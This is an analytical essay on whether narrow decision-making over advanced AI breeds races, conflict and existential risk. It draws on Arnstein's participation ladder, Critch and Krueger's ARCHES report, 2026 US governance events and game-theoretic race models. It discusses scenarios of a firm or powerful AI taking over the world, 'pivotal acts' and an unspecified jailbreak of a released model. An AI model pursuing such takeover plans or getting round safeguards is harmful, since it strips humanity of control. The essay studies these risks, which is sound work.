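# Does deciding on world-altering technology without broad input lead to conflict and existential risk?

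## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

A *world-altering technology*, as the term is used here, is one whose use would change living conditions or the balance of power for most of humanity, whether or not they agree. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Climate engineering (deliberately cooling the planet, such as by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere) could be another, and so could advanced AI. Usually only a few people can decide how to use such a technology. Some researchers think this is dangerous in itself, because the people with no part in the decision will fight it, and the fight could end in human extinction or a collapse with no recovery.

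Suppose a company finishes an AI system so good at research and hacking that whoever runs it will stay ahead of every other company and state. The directors believe the system is safe and switch it on without asking their government, their competitors or anyone abroad. A week later a rival state finds out. It had no chance to ask how the company tested the system, and it has no promise about what the company will do next. It could speed up its own AI programme and skip some of the testing. It could also obstruct the company through courts, sanctions or sabotage, or bomb the data centres while it still can. On this view, all of those responses leave the world in more danger than before, and the directors' good intentions do little to reduce that danger.

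The claim is easier to examine as a chain:

1. A few people decide alone how to use a world-altering technology.
2. Those left out object, or feel threatened.
3. They race, resist or attack.
4. The resulting conflict raises *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Any of these links could be weak, and different evidence bears on each. The first fails if small groups can't really decide alone. Laws, investors, staff and foreign governments may constrain an AI company so much that its decisions aren't really its own. The second fails if outsiders mostly don't mind being left out. People live with many decisions they had no part in, so showing that having a say makes a difference would require comparing people who had a say over some technology with people who didn't.

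The third link is the hardest to test, because rivals have other reasons to race. If the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb on the same schedule whatever Washington had told it, then being left out did not cause that race. Similarly, to conclude that exclusion causes violence, we would need to find that excluded groups rebel more often than otherwise similar groups that share power. As for the last link, most conflicts do far less harm than extinction would, and a few may make people safer, such as a protest movement that delays a reckless project.

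### From being told to holding a veto

A *stakeholder* is any person, group or state whose prospects depend on the decision. For a world-altering technology that is nearly everyone, so stakeholders can't all take part directly. *Broad input* therefore has to mean that most kinds of stakeholder have a real chance to affect the decision, but this definition doesn't settle how much of a chance they need.

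Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, wrote the standard account of it for city politics. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts the ways American officials involved poor residents in urban programmes into eight rungs, by how much power the residents got. The rungs fit three terms that matter for the claim. *Voice* is the chance to be heard before a decision, without power over the result. *Shared control* means that several parties hold binding power. *Exclusion* means having neither.

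| Rung | What the participants get | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A seat on a rubber-stamp committee | Exclusion |
| 2. Therapy | Activities meant to "cure" them | Exclusion |
| 3. Informing | News of the plan, with no channel back | Exclusion |
| 4. Consultation | Surveys and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Voice |
| 5. Placation | A few seats, and the right to advise | Voice |
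| 6. Partnership | Joint planning under rules that neither side can change alone | Shared control |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto | Shared control |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of the programme | Control by the former outsiders |

The fit is rough. Arnstein grouped informing and consultation together as "tokenism", and one of her examples shows why. In Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a half-black, half-white neighbourhood asked why the city wanted four playgrounds in the white part and two in the black part. An official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most residents didn't follow it, but they endorsed the plan. An AI company could easily hold a meeting like that.

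In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called a large public meeting about a grant proposal they had already written. When residents demanded to know why nobody had involved them in the drafting, the officials asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic, which one observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. Arnstein blames this meeting, and a long history of similar ones, for the residents' later demand to control the programme. They largely got that control through a neighbourhood corporation, which ended up with 11 of the 21 seats on the programme's board and $110,000 of the $117,000 planning grant.

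So a government that runs a consultation and then ignores it may end up with angrier people than one that never asked, which complicates the case for "more input" as a cure for conflict. Still, the evidence is thin. Arnstein was an advocate who called her own typology provocative, and her cases are disputes over things like clinics and playgrounds between people who lived under one legal system. These disputes also turned out rather well. Of the 75 cities in the first round of the federal Model Cities programme, about 15 came to share significant power with residents. In all but one of those, exclusion led to angry demands, which brought the city to negotiate and ended the exclusion.

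### Who makes the claim

Andrew Critch, a mathematician doing AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a short version of the claim in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that people will try to spread power around as it accumulates. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked why, Critch answered, "People fear power." Perry wasn't sure that they do. Critch replied that people who see something much more powerful than themselves tend to fear and oppose it, and that people also fear having power themselves. He said that members of a team that plans to take over the world will start to wonder whether they are the villains.

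Critch imagines a firm, Alpha Corp, that announces it will build a superintelligent machine (one that far exceeds humans across most mental work) and use it to make the world good. He thinks Alpha Corp could find a few employees for this. But he argues that the winners in AI development will be big teams, that a big team will include people who think taking over the world is a bad plan, and that outsiders will push back as well. He is just as doubtful about safety researchers who want to make the first powerful AI so strong that it prevents all others, an idea now usually called a "pivotal act". He grants that the logic is valid but thinks the idea is politically crazy, because a plan to take over the world and then save it alienates the people whose help the planners would need.

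This differs somewhat from the four-link chain. Opposition stops Alpha Corp early, perhaps before it has decided anything for anybody. Critch expects control over AI to spread out as companies hand tasks and responsibilities to one another, unless states militarise the technology and scare other states into doing the same. If he is right, the first link will often fail. The danger he rates highest is that nobody is in charge, which is close to the opposite of control by a small group. Many companies and states would each do their own job, but none would take responsibility for the harm, much as a clinic and an insurer may each leave a botched medical bill to the other. His remark about fear sounds plausible, but he gives no data for it, and the second link needs some.

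Critch and Krueger (2020) stated the claim more clearly three months earlier in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the report that the interview was about. They argue that outside stakeholders will have a strong motive to own or share control of any powerful AI system because of what it can do. The system's creators may also fall out over its use. If the design makes control hard to share, competitors come under some pressure to race for a say in how the technology is first used, and easier sharing would relieve that pressure. Unsafe races are in turn one of the social conditions that could lead someone to release AI that humanity can't survive. This argument covers the whole chain, but only for racing, since the passage on shared control doesn't mention sabotage or war.

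Critch and Krueger also describe how disagreement could lead to disaster without any fighting. Somebody might want to build a system that guards against extinction, for example by watching the world's factories for signs that a group is about to make a very destructive weapon easy to produce. Such a system would be powerful and open to misuse, so there would be strong pressure to put a geopolitically diverse group in charge of it. If the parties can't agree on who should be in that group, nobody builds the system. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave the more extreme example of an AI that spreads self-replicating laboratories across the planet to absorb carbon dioxide. He said people won't let that happen, and anyone who wants to make a change that big will have to involve many of them in the decision.

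Parts of the argument are much older than AI safety. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino observed that "affected publics demand a role in technically based decisionmaking", with nuclear power and genetic engineering in mind. His observation is the second link in the argument, but it concerns technology in general and doesn't mention extinction.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a softer and more recent version of the claim. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led its working group together. It warns that export controls, technological blockades and zero-sum thinking leave countries less able and less willing to take part in AI safety efforts. In this version, excluded countries stop cooperating rather than attack anyone, and the world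 handles shared risks worse as a result. The claim deserves some caution because many of the contributors work for Chinese companies and state bodies, which have an obvious interest in the end of export controls, and because the passage cites a source for the claim that such controls backfire on the countries that impose them but none for the claim that they make countries less willing to take part. Denying a country chips also differs from denying it a say. A state could have a full vote on global AI rules and still be unable to buy the hardware, or the reverse, and it is not obvious which would make it more hostile.

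### Conflict, judgement and fairness

People who favour broad input tend to mix three arguments. The first is that exclusion causes conflict, because it leads excluded people to race, resist or attack. The second is that a small group makes worse decisions, because it knows less or accepts risks that others would refuse. The third is that it is unfair, and so wrong, to decide other people's future without them, whatever happens afterwards.

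Critch makes the judgement argument with an imaginary committee that controls a powerful AI. One member would risk a global disaster for the sake of research against ageing. Another doesn't care about ageing but would take the same risk for space travel. Neither will accept the danger for the other's project, so the committee waits until it can act more safely. All the members want to avoid human extinction, so they keep that aim when they bargain, while their separate ambitions tend to cancel out. Critch and Krueger also argue that with two groups in charge, public safety has two advocates instead of one. They add that more groups don't automatically make for more safety, because coordination gets harder, members may fall into groupthink, and a danger that worries everyone can end up with no one responsible for it.

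The committee story doesn't depend on outsiders getting angry, since a lone group might gamble with everyone's lives even if the rest of humanity were perfectly docile. The conflict argument applies even to a group that decides wisely, because a rival state can't tell from outside that the decision is wise. A remedy for one problem may also fail to fix the other. A secret panel of very different experts might improve a decision without calming anyone, and a treaty that every major power helped to write might keep the peace even if it rested on bad science.

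The fairness argument may well be the best of the three, but evidence about arms races or protests could not confirm or refute it. The other two include predictions, so evidence can count for or against them.

### The strong form and the weak form

In its strong form, the claim is that deciding without broad input usually leads to catastrophe. After a few people decide alone, three more steps must follow. For all three to happen more than half the time, each needs a probability of about 80% given the one before (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51). Very few people controlled nuclear weapons in 1945, and an arms race followed, but humanity has survived for more than eighty years since. One run of history can't rule out a risk of a few per cent, but it makes "usually" hard to believe.

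The weak form is that exclusion raises the odds. In other words, exclusion is an *existential risk factor*, a condition that adds to existential risk without being a catastrophe of that size itself. If exclusion matters only through the hostility it provokes, the added risk is a product of two differences:

added risk = (h₁ − h₀) × (c₁ − c₀)

Here h₁ is the chance of a serious hostile response when a few decide alone, and h₀ is the chance of one when they seek broad input. The chance of existential catastrophe is c₁ if there is such a response and c₀ if there isn't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that deciding alone raises the chance of a hostile response from 30% to 50%, and that such a response raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 2%. The added risk is then (h₁ − h₀)(c₁ − c₀) = 0.20 × 0.015, or 0.3 percentage points, which is a significant increase when the whole of humanity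 is at stake.

The weak form could fail in three ways. If rivals would be just as hostile when included in the decision, the first bracket in the formula is zero and exclusion adds no risk, however terrible the conflict. If the hostility never comes close to threatening civilisation's survival, the second bracket is close to zero. Acting alone might also lower the risk in a way the formula leaves out, for instance if a careful group used its lead to stop a reckless one. With the numbers above, a reduction of more than 0.3 percentage points would make exclusion the safer choice overall.

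Critch uses "existential risk" to mean extinction only, because people can agree on what extinction is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, also counts outcomes in which humanity survives but its potential is permanently and drastically reduced, such as a dictatorship that never ends. By Bostrom's definition, a small group could cause an existential catastrophe without any conflict, by gaining permanent control, and that risk would add to whatever the formula gives.

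Critch and Krueger defend the weak form. They write of "some degree" of pressure to race and say explicitly that they are not predicting the disasters they describe. So their report describes a mechanism but does not estimate the size of the two differences. Any estimate has to come from the record of actual arms races, rebellions and fights over technology.

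## Who decides about advanced AI today, and who is left out?

The argument starts from the claim that a few people decide alone. For advanced AI in late 2026, it is easier to defend the claim that few people decide than that they decide alone. A handful of company heads make most of the decisions, but a small group of US officials has begun to overrule them, and courts, states and towns sometimes obstruct them.

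Four decisions matter most:

| Decision | Who takes it | Who else can block or change it |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Company leaders | Local authorities, by refusing data centres |
| When to release, and to whom | Company leaders, and since June 2026 US officials too | The US Commerce Department, through export controls; in China, the internet regulator |
| What risk to accept | Company leaders and their boards | Legislatures; courts, usually after the harm |
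| Whether to slow down | Each company for itself | The US and Chinese governments, which could each impose a slowdown at home |

### Company heads and officials

An American company doesn't need government permission to train a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on television in September 2026 that pacing progress "sometimes" meant not training a model, a decision the company makes for itself. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

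Boards can in principle stop a chief executive, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes. Employees have even less power. OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity, according to a New York Times report cited by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Months later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

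In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for releasing AI models that are very good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order gives officials no authority to require a licence.

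Ten days later the government used a different power, imposing export controls three days after Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic had to disable its new models (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

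Two people told CNBC that by July the administration was also dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". That seems about right, since a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model has a good reason to comply.

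So somebody outside the company can now block a release, but this has hardly broadened input into the decision. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the companies know the scheme's terms but the public doesn't, because the administration decided not to publish them. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the scheme covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI warns that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics.

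China's government has more formal control over the release of AI systems. Since 2023, its internet regulator has required a security assessment before a company offers most kinds of chatbot to the public. The regulator answers to the Communist Party rather than to voters, so in China too, a small group of officials oversees the small group of people who run the companies.

### What the White House accord leaves to the companies

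On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a two-page accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor assesses it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

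Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies hire the auditors themselves. None of the four layers lets an outsider stop a training run or a release, and the accord doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. They are to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

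The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It soon told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This could matter more than the accord's soft wording suggests, since a court or legislature might later act on an auditor's report or an incident report. For now, the companies mostly answer to themselves and to a few officials.

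Nobody clearly decides whether to slow AI development. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea two days later, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that Trump then called a "STRONG AND SMART" president the only guardrail AI needs and claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

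Any company can slow down alone, but it risks falling behind the others, and the companies say antitrust law keeps them from agreeing to slow down together. Under the accord, however, they do meet regularly to set safety standards. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that this looks like a soft antitrust waiver, which the administration can choose to honour only for coordination it likes. The FTC was already investigating several of the signatories when its chairman attended the signing. This situation is closer to the danger Critch rates highest, that nobody is in charge, than to his imaginary Alpha Corp.

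### Countries and citizens outside the room

In November 2025 Amodei told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about advanced AI, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation. Cooper then asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). His answer proves fairly little, since nobody elects the heads of car or drug companies either. The important question is whether people can affect these decisions in some other way.

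Most of humanity has almost no say in decisions about advanced AI. About four in five people live outside the US and China, the two countries whose companies build the most advanced models, and almost none of them are citizens of either. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members (61%) belonged to none of them. Only seven countries, all rich, belonged to all seven.

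The count is now out of date. One of the seven initiatives was the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which had 28 signatories, according to MeriTalk. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, so the share of countries outside every agreement has probably fallen. The UN General Assembly has also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where every member state can speak. But joining may give a government little influence. The New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", so a government can sign it and still have no power over what a company in California trains.

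Americans can vote for the officials who oversee most of the leading companies, but many of them want more caution than they are getting. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin gives neither the sample sizes nor the full questions. The wording matters because someone who only opposes a data centre near their home could support a pause that covers construction. The Quinnipiac question does mention a drawback, slower AI development, but most respondents might not expect it to affect them.

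The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute has an obvious interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the other two polls. All three polls support the first link of the chain better than the second, because people can want more regulation without resenting their own exclusion.

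The institute published its Statement on Superintelligence at about the same time, in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is unusual because it would give the public something like a veto, even over a system that every expert thought safe.

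More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign when it came out. The signers' politics are unusually varied, but they chose to sign, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. The statement also leaves open how to measure buy-in and whose counts, and requiring a majority of Americans would be a very different test from requiring a majority of humanity.

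### Elections, courts and customers

This account arguably exaggerates the exclusion. Americans elected the president who rejects a slowdown and the Congress that hasn't passed a law on AI safety. Declining to regulate is also a decision, and elected officials made it. But those elections were also about many other issues, and people in other countries had no say in them.

By Rogelberg's count, all 50 US states have introduced AI bills and 38 have adopted transparency or safety measures. Duball notes that the states' efforts focus on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions. A few laws go further. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the makers of the most capable models. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write SB 53 and similar laws from New York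 and Illinois into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would extend some protections nationwide but might prevent states from passing stricter ones.

Courts and towns also have power, but over smaller things. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack could cost OpenAI money and change how it tests models, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But courts mostly act after harm has occurred, which would be too late to prevent extinction. Local authorities can refuse a data centre. Opposition to data centres has grown enough that, according to Trump, the companies agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to cut energy costs. He also said that if the opposition continued, the data centres would go overseas or elsewhere, so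 a town's refusal may only move the project.

More than a billion customers use AI, nearly all by choice. One might expect them to stop if they thought its harms far outweighed its benefits. Altman has made a related argument against very strict safeguards. He thinks the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits and for people's freedom to use the technology as they like.

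Austin answers that the vast majority of people would refuse that trade if they had any say. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, objects that the companies race while the American people bear the costs. Both objections assume that using a product isn't consent to superintelligence. Someone who pays for help with a spreadsheet has agreed only to that. The company may spend the money on training something far more powerful, and the customer can't pay for one without the other.

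Refusing to buy AI products wouldn't help much either. A person who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool and still faces almost the same danger, so it can be sensible to use AI every day and wish that nobody were building superintelligence. The danger also extends to people who have never used AI. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He argued that a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority just by staying aboard instead of jumping into the sea.

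The critics seem right about superintelligence. But heavy use is decent evidence that people value the AI they have now, and a ban on today's products would override their wishes too. Customers could also put real pressure on the companies by leaving in large numbers.

### Voice, control and veto

Most people with no voice live under governments that neither host a leading developer nor control a market that developers need. Their only choice is whether to buy the product. Some researchers have proposed a global citizens' assembly to give them a hearing. Children and people not yet born have no voice either, although they have the most future to lose.

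Many more groups can voice their views on advanced AI but don't control the decisions. American voters can complain to their representatives, and employees can warn their managers or resign. Most governments can speak at summits and the UN. Scientists and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence get plenty of attention, but nobody has to do what they ask.

Only a few people and governments can block advanced AI projects, and none can block all of them. A company's leaders can stop their own project, and the US administration can block an American release, as it did with Fable 5. Congress could stop much more if it could agree on a law. China's government has similar power over Chinese companies, and the European Union can keep a model out of its own market. Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off the supply of advanced chips, because the most important chipmaker is based in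 Taiwan and the most important maker of chipmaking machines is based in the Netherlands. But neither the US nor the Chinese government can veto what the other country's companies build, and Trump describes AI as a contest between the two countries with no "second place".

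## Why would being left out make rivals race?

A government that can't veto a foreign AI project, and doesn't expect the project's owners to consult it, can still fund its own project and try to finish first. This is why Critch and Krueger expect competitors to race when control is hard to share. Two states might both prefer a slow and careful project, but each would hurry if it expected the slower state to get no say.

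The result is a *development race*, in which competitors accept more danger than they otherwise would in order to build a technology first. Critch and Krueger expect racing teams to move resources from safety to capability. They also expect weaker security, because teams in a hurry will find it hard to guard against theft or accidental release. A military or terrorist group in the race might switch on its system as a last-ditch attack on the others.

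Critch and Krueger propose making joint oversight by companies and governments so easy and attractive that developers have much less reason to race (their objective 7.2). This is partly a design problem. For example, a system could take account of the beliefs and values of several users instead of obeying one owner. The overseers could also exchange information or make commitments to each other. Critch and Krueger admit that antitrust law might be an obstacle, since companies that share control of a system could also collude against everyone else.

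This argument applies only to competitors who might win. China's government may race if it expects no say over American AI, but Bolivia's can't, however unfairly it is treated. Including just the few states and companies that could build the technology themselves might therefore be enough to stop a race, even though that is far from broad input. For the exclusion of other countries to lead to conflict, they would have to supply money and talent to one of the racers or cause trouble in some other way.

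The first use also has to matter a lot. If the runner-up could build an equally powerful system a year later and use it freely, a say over the first system wouldn't be worth much extra danger.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a way to think about how strong the pressure to race could be, with a simple mathematical model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The model has five quantities:

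- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or how fast it could go without any precautions. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, some teams are so much better than others that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
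- e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Teams therefore don't care who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

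In one example, two teams have µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε.
2. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains ε × es.
3. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. That costs it ε/2.
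4. So cutting pays as long as es is greater than ½. The teams settle at s = 1/(2e), or at complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more.

With e = 1, both teams settle at a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of its wins end in disaster. Both would expect 0.5 if they were completely safe, so the race makes both worse off. With e = 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

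Inclusion could plausibly act through e, the enmity between teams, although the model doesn't represent votes, hearings or treaties. A team that would keep some control over the winner's system if it lost has less to fear from losing, so it gives up less safety to avoid it. A say without control would presumably lower e by less than shared control would, and a team that announced a plan to dominate everyone would probably raise it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, but they don't estimate e for any real competitor. Until somebody measures how much a say lowers e, nobody can use the model to work out how much a say would improve safety.

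Sharing money could do the same job. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model: the winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. The losers then mind losing less, because part of the prize goes to causes they care about instead of to a competitor. Enmity falls from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d is how much the firms dislike the donations, on the same scale as e. Suppose that e = 1, d = 0.5 and the winner must give away two-thirds of the prize. Enmity falls to 0.5, as in the safer example above, yet no firm has gained any say over another firm's AI.

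Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, though they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it. A company that fears for its profits might accept the deal, but a state that fears domination probably wouldn't. Shared control may be the only thing that lowers e by much for such a state.

### More teams and more openness

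So far the teams have known nothing about anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
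| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lowering enmity reduces the chance of disaster in every row, but eliminates it only in the case worked out above. With five teams, halving enmity still leaves at least a 60% chance of disaster.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If there are five teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model by The Anh Han of Teesside University and three colleagues, gives a similar result for another reason. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one ignores safety, and that team then wins. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only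 weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The effect of including a rival therefore depends on how it is done. Letting a rival help run an existing project leaves the number of teams unchanged, and merging two projects reduces it by one. Giving a rival the chips and know-how to build its own system adds a team, and the extra danger could outweigh any goodwill.

Openness can also backfire, because when capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is. It sets its safety at the gap between them divided by e, the highest level that doesn't tempt the rival to undercut it. A smaller gap therefore means less safety. Two teams with µ = 1 are a third of a point apart on average, so with e = 1 the winner's average safety is one-third, which gives the 67% in the table.

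Suppose two bitter rivals (enmity e = 1) know neither their own capability nor each other's, and the chance of disaster is 50%. They then agree to inspections that reveal both capabilities. Even if the inspections build enough trust to lower enmity to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises to 59%. The inspections reduce the risk only if enmity falls below about 0.63.

However, the assumption of total ignorance fits AI companies in 2026 poorly. Armstrong and colleagues made it because in 2013 nobody knew how hard it would be to build powerful AI. Companies now know their own results and can test each other's released models. In the table, if teams already know their own capability, revealing every team's capability does no harm at e = 1 and helps at e = 0.5. It can still do harm when skill matters more. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, full openness raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%.

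There is also a good argument that secrecy is the bigger danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm can hold back on the understanding that it will speed up if the other does. If firms can hide their progress for a while, cheating becomes more tempting because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the older model choose their safety level once and can't make such bargains. Real developers keep watching each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for inspections that continue throughout a race.

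### Racing for profit

Enmity combines all the reasons a rival minds losing: lost profits, lost prestige, and fear of what the winner will do. Giving rivals a say over the winner's system would mostly reduce the fear. If companies race mainly for money, they might share control of the technology's most dangerous uses and still hurry to sell it first.

In theory, profit alone can produce a very dangerous race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build AGI, AI that matches humans across most mental work. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they can expect to lose by reaching AGI. No firm in the model wants a say over how the others use their systems. Consolidating the industry can improve welfare in some conditions, but this fits poorly with broad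 input because it would leave fewer companies in charge.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the race comes from competition for a commercial prize. The model follows three AI companies from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months in the model when the companies race. It would take 69 months if they all followed the same rule on how much computing power to use for research, chosen to suit the companies as a group.

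Rivals race partly because they are competing for the prize. Another reason is that each company bears only part of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe would destroy its competitors' business too. If racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the prize before the other cause eliminates more than 90% of the extra risk that racing adds. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it eliminates 69%. These shares depend on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk in the first case and 44% in the second.

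Gan never directly measures how strongly the prize motivates companies, so exclusion may explain more of the race than those percentages suggest. The model assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and Gan sets the strength of the commercial contest to whatever would make them do so. Anything else that makes companies hurry, including fear of having no say, would therefore count as part of the contest. The calculation shows that a race this fast needs some strong motive besides impatience and unshared danger, but not that the motive is money.

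The common rule is perhaps more telling, because it cuts the risk of catastrophe to about 4% in the 75% case even though nobody outside the companies has any say in it. The White House accord doesn't have this effect in Gan's model, because it lets each company choose its own speed. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

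Companies might slow down even without a rule requiring it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but if it is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race, and they can hold back even though neither has a say in the other's decisions. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that has fallen behind still races to catch up, even when the leader pauses.

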